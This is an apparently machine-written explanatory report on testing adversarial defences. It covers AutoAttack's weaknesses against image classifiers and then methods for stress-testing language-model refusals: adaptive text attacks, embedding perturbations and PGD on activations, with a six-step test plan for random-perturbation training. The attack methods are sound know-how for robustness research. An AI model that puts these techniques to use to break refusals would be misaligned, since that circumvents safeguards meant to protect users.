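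AutoAttack is still a popular benchmark in 2026, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), but it can't adapt to a defence. It left a k-Winners-Take-All network with 18.5% accuracy, whereas the adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced a similar network's accuracy to almost zero. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, recommend it as a minimum test.

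The defence that Zhang and colleagues examined combines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. It also combines predictions from several layers with a ranking rule called CrossMax. They adapted PGD to it in stages:

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
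| The same, with gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Each figure is an average of ten runs on 100 images. The largest gain on CIFAR-10 came from removing the masking component, and none of the techniques were new.

AutoAttack also isn't designed for defences that run an optimisation for each input at prediction time. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) retested nine of these and found lower accuracy than reported for all of them. One defence's accuracy fell from 51.0% to 3.7%, and four defences made the underlying network less robust.

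One of the original evaluations used AutoAttack for a transfer test. By default, AutoAttack returns the unperturbed image whenever it fails, so most of the images in the test were clean. The defence appeared to have 60.9% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 52.2% when Croce and colleagues transferred real perturbations.

For ordinary adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack is much more reliable, because nothing changes at prediction time and most known masking tricks are absent. Its robust accuracy figures can still be too high. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) chose combinations of attacks automatically. These combinations gave a lower robust accuracy than the best evaluation known at the time on 29 of 45 leading RobustBench defences.

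### Testing language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attacks adapted to a language-model defence usually succeed where fixed ones fail. Gradient attacks are harder to adapt for text than for images, because the gradient describes how the loss responds to a tiny change in a token's embedding, while the attacker has to replace the whole token. Between the old embedding and the new one, the loss may rise at first and then fall again. The failure of a token attack such as GCG is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend attacks that search over text directly.

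Perturbing the embeddings avoids the jump between discrete tokens. It is also a stricter test, because an attacker who can set the embeddings freely can reproduce any prompt of the same length and also reach many points that match no prompt. If the size of the perturbation is limited, the attack covers only tokens whose embeddings are close to the original ones. When an embedding attack succeeds, there may be no real prompt with the same effect, so the result doesn't refute a defence that claims only to resist text attacks.

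An attack may make a model more likely to begin with a compliant sentence, but the reply can still end in a refusal or nonsense, so the tester has to judge complete replies.

For a fair comparison, random and gradient-directed perturbations must also have the same length at the same layer, since a long random vector can do more damage than a short gradient-directed one. The random attack needs several seeds, because its success rate can vary widely between them, and both attacks need equal compute.

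Computing a gradient with respect to activations takes roughly as much computation as the forward pass it follows, so each gradient step takes about as much as two forward passes. A tester should therefore compare an attack with 100 gradient steps to the best of about 200 random draws. If each random vector has a 1% chance of breaking a refusal and the draws are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 will succeed.

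### A test plan for random-perturbation training

A developer can use the following plan to test whether a language model trained on random perturbations of its activations also resists gradient-directed ones.

1. State the threat model: which layers and tokens the attacker can perturb, and the largest L2 length allowed, as a fraction of the activation's length. Assume that the attacker has the final weights.
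2. Prepare three comparison models: the original, one fine-tuned on the same examples without perturbations, and one trained on PGD perturbations of the same length. The second shows how much of any gain comes from fine-tuning alone.
3. Run the random attack with at least ten seeds. Report single draws and the best of many draws separately. Also test the average of several successful vectors, which can reveal a shared harmful direction.
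4. Run PGD against each finished model from at least ten random starts, with one loss that favours a harmful reply and another that penalises refusal. Double the number of steps until the success rate stops rising. If the model uses noise at prediction time, average the gradients over it.
5. Check for masking with a gradient-free attack and with PGD perturbations transferred from the comparison models. Then remove the length limit and confirm that PGD can force the target text.
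6. Repeat the tests on prompts and layers left out of training, and add embedding attacks and adapted text attacks.

Both attacks should test perturbations with lengths from about a hundredth of the activation's length up to its full length. The success rate can drop when perturbations are long enough to make replies incoherent, so the tester should count a prompt as broken at a given length budget if any perturbation within that budget worked.

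The main result would be a curve of success rate against budget for each attack and model. A useful summary is the budget at which an attack breaks half the prompts. The tester should also report how many prompts at least one attack broke, and how often each model answers harmless requests. With 100 prompts, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so detecting small differences takes several hundred prompts.

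Suppose random vectors break half the prompts at 0.4 times the activation's length before training and at 0.8 times afterwards. If PGD breaks half of them at 0.01 times that length both before and after, training has protected the model only against random directions. If PGD now takes 0.02, the protection extends to the gradient direction, provided that the model fine-tuned without perturbations doesn't show the same gain. Even then, an attacker with the gradient could break half the prompts with a perturbation one fortieth as long as a random one would have to be.
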